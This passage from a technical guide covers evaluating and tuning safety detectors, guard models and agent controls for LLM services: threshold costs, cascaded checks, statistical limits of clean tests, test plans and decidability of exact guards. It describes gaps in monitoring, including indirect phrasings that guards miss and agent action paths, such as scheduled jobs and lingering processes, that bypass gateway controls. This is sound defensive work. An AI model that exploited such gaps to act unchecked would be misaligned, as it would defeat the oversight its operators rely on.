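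| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faults caught | 70 | 90 |
| Faults missed | 30 | 10 |
| Sound answers flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Total cost with review by a person | £1,669 | £1,085 |
| Total cost with automatic deletion | £1,995 | £2,975 |

With the base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$ as before, and with $C_m$ and $C_f$ for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the expected cost of deletion per answer is

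$$b\,(1-d)\,C_m + (1-b)\,f\,C_f.$$

At threshold 80 this is $0.01 \times 0.3 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 5$, or about £0.20.

The cheaper threshold is 60 for review and 80 for deletion. The difference comes from the 416 answers that score between 60 and 80, of which only 20 are faulty. Reviewing them costs £416 and prevents £1,000 of harm. Deleting them prevents the same harm but loses 396 sound answers, worth £1,980. A team that tunes a detector for reviewers and later automates the deletions therefore has to raise the threshold. (The review figures assume that the reviewer is always right, which is optimistic when 85% of the flags are false.)

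If $p$ is the probability that an answer is faulty, deleting it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m},$$

which is about 9% here. Reviewing it is worthwhile above 2%. The answers between the two thresholds are faulty 4.8% of the time, so they are worth reviewing but not deleting. A detector's score usually isn't a true probability, so the developer has to measure the share of faulty answers at each score on labelled traffic.

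Some common ways to set a threshold ignore how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest $d - f$. That threshold is best only if a miss is $(1-b)/b$ times as bad as a false alarm, or 99 times at a base rate of 1%. In the example, the index would pick 60, which is the wrong threshold for deletion. The default of 0.5 is no safer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that the F1 scores of two guard models, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. If a guard returns only a label such as "unsafe", the developer can still get a score from the probability the model gave to the label's first token, as *TWGuard* (2026) does, and set a threshold on that.

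### Using two thresholds

An application can also set two thresholds, so that it acts at once on high scores, passes low ones and checks the rest again. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a decision model, in front of a small language model. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. With a single threshold of 0.5 on the prompt, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the safe ones. With two thresholds, it blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and had Jev check the language model's answers to the rest. This system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the safe ones.

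Which version is better depends on how common harmful prompts are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a wrong refusal. If 1% of prompts were harmful, two thresholds would be better at these rates unless a harmful answer were more than about 210 times as bad as a wrong refusal. On ordinary traffic that ratio would probably be lower, because few safe prompts sound as dangerous as the ones in the test.

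The second check blocked 13 of the 79 answers it examined, but a manual review found that six of the 13 were safe, including one about choking an opponent in judo. Jev received the answers without the questions, which may have contributed to these mistakes.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tuned the thresholds on the test prompts. The small gains over a retuned single threshold didn't appear consistently on prompts they had set aside. A developer should therefore choose thresholds on one set of cases and measure the results on another.

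Another option is to train a second model to estimate how likely each of the guard's verdicts is to be correct, and accept only the verdicts with a high estimate. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), this method accepted about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts if the service tolerated errors in 10% of those accepted. The other 64% would need another check, so the method may save less work than it seems to.

### How errors add up across checks

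False alarms add up across checks, as they do across the pieces of a streamed answer. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of clean answers together flag about 4.9% of them ($1 - 0.99^5$). To keep the total at 1%, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.2%. The total is lower if the checks tend to flag the same clean answers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested safety monitors that each wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The best pair together flagged 1.8%. Of 344 harmful requests that the model would answer, the pair missed 108 and the best single monitor missed 153. But when Karne loosened the single monitor until it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, it missed 116. Most of the pair's advantage therefore came from accepting more false alarms. This applies only to checks for the same fault, because a looser secret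 scan still can't find a fabricated citation.

Two checks for the same fault can also miss the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% and a judging model missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When two judging models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected. It therefore seems better to combine rules with a model than to add a second model, provided the rules cover the subject. The same rules missed 53% of actions from a field they weren't written for.

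### What a clean test proves

Suppose a detector catches all 300 faulty cases in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. More generally, if a detector misses none of $n$ cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one miss in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

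The same rule applies to false alarms. A detector that passes all 300 sound answers in a test could still wrongly flag up to 1% of sound answers in use. In a service that gives a million answers a day, that could mean nearly 10,000 false alarms daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sound answers with no false alarms.

A test with no failures is weak evidence about rare faults. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that fails either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. If the two rates seemed equally likely before testing, Kaur calculates that the higher one would still have about a 44% chance of being right after 520 prompts with no failures. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, no test of this kind with a feasible number of prompts would be enough.

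The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of each of ten jailbreaks don't count as 300 independent cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published miss rate of "0%" means little without the number of cases and the rounding. Four misses in 1,000 would round to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

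A developer can set the threshold just low enough to catch every known faulty example, a method *Beyond Red-Teaming* also covers. With 100 examples, as in that paper's test, the check could still miss up to about 3% of new faults of the same kind.

### A test plan

The test set needs faulty and sound cases for each fault, including sound cases that look faulty.

| Fault | Faulty cases | Hard sound cases |
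|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | An invented paper with a real DOI | A paper published last week; an old report with no DOI |
| Unsupported citation | A real judgment with its outcome reversed | A fair paraphrase; a comparison that needs two sources |
| Jailbroken text | A harmful answer to an innocent question | Racist abuse quoted in a history lesson; advice on judo |
| Leaked secret | A password given without an introduction; a key followed by a full stop | A commit hash; the user's own address |
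| Malformed output | A missing field; a guest who leaves before arriving | An empty optional field; the surname O'Brien |

The developer should report false positives on the hard cases separately from those on ordinary answers, because a pooled rate would depend mostly on how many hard cases the set contains.

Faulty cases should come from the service's own model and subject area. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of the malicious instructions in another, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. The wording of harmful requests also matters. Karne wrote 647 of them in blunt and indirect versions. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. A test that uses blunt requests therefore mostly measures whether a guard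 catches what the model would have refused anyway. Developers should test output checks on harmful answers that the model gave.

**Unflagged traffic.** Reviewing flagged answers measures a detector's precision, but finding its misses requires sampling unflagged answers. The detector described at the start flagged 67 of 1,000 answers, and 18 of those flags were correct. If a reviewer finds no faults in 300 unflagged answers, up to 1% of the other 933 could still be faulty, which is about nine answers. The detector could then have caught as few as 66% of the faulty answers. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds misses faster, but the developer then has to weight the results to match real traffic.

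The test should score the detector's classifications separately from the text the reader gets, because a detector can find a fault that the rewriting model then makes worse, or miss a harmful prompt that the main model refuses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the best single threshold was 0.60 for classifying harmful prompts and 0.74 for the final outcomes, though they used slightly different measures for the two.

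Testers also need to decide whether a "needs review" verdict counts as a catch or a miss. One of Yang's judging models missed 1.4% of bad actions when these verdicts counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses. They should count as catches only if someone will review the case in time.

Checks that work separately can fail when combined, so the whole system needs testing too. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an agent's memory, and one component lost access to the stored data, failing on every question. The crash revealed the problem, but a silent failure might have been mistaken for a valid result.

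The developer should rerun the same cases after any change of model, prompt or database. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response, so the application should log that name. Newer models aren't always better at catching bad actions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. Part of that difference may come from the test setup, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 and wrongly flagged only 6.

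Repeating the same test can give a different result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single test of whether a model refuses a prompt agreed with the majority result of 20 tests 92.5% of the time. Using three tests raised the agreement to 95%.

### Which agent actions a control checks

Testing a check's verdicts doesn't reveal which actions never reach the check. An agent can call a tool, but it can also start a program, write a file or open a network connection. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, November 2026) presents a tool that measures which of these actions a control checks.

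One analysis lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and which of them a control could check from different positions. A basic gateway, which sits between the agent's software and its tool servers, always checks only one path, tool calls sent over HTTP. A control inside the agent's software checks five. One in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it handles low-level events such as opening a file and can't link them to the tool calls that caused them. Five paths, including jobs handed to a scheduler and processes that keep running after the tool call ends, bypass every position outside the kernel.

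To test this, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions and compared each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. They classed each action as *checked*, *bypassed* or *prevented* (blocked by something other than the control's policy, such as a network filter). Controls inside the agent's software and at a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A real kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. The figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit, and an actual product may fall well short of it.

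The 15 test actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

One part of the method would be useful for any output check. Before each run, the tool sends an action that the control must block, and it starts the test only if the control blocks it. A developer could similarly send a fake key through the secret scan after every update.

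### Which policies a check can enforce perfectly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a check could avoid all mistakes. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a *guard* as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, so the difficulty is in making it exact.

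Their main theorem, from November 2026, assumes that the model can produce every finite string of characters. An exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, the guard can run it. Conversely, if there is an exact guard, a program can check any string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then using the guard's verdict. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

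For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound guard, meaning one that never passes a forbidden output, must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A ban on programs that would delete a hotel's bookings is undecidable. A program might run a calculation and delete the bookings only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine for every calculation whether it ends. A ban on false arithmetic statements is also undecidable.

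Still, many practical policies are decidable. Amer and colleagues give the example of a list of banned phrases. The same reasoning applies to searching for a known password, comparing citation labels with a fixed list, and validating a record against an ordinary schema. A ban on harmful programs also becomes decidable if every program must stop within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the program's text. But a guard that enforces its policy exactly can still miss leaks if the policy is inadequate, for example if it bans only one way of writing a password.

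The theorem doesn't apply directly to services that limit answer length. A limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if it is only an enormous list. Finding a usable one may still be impractical.

The theorem also doesn't show how often a guard will be wrong in practice, because the infinitely many mistakes might all be on outputs that almost never occur. But attackers look for those outputs. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs £1 million. The expected loss is then at least £1 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy about meaning or effects specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce something.

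For an agent, it can be easier to control actions than to judge text. No guard can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete the bookings just by examining its text, but a monitor can stop any program that is about to send the delete command. The monitor is exact only if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. None of the controls in Toyoda and colleagues' tests met both conditions.
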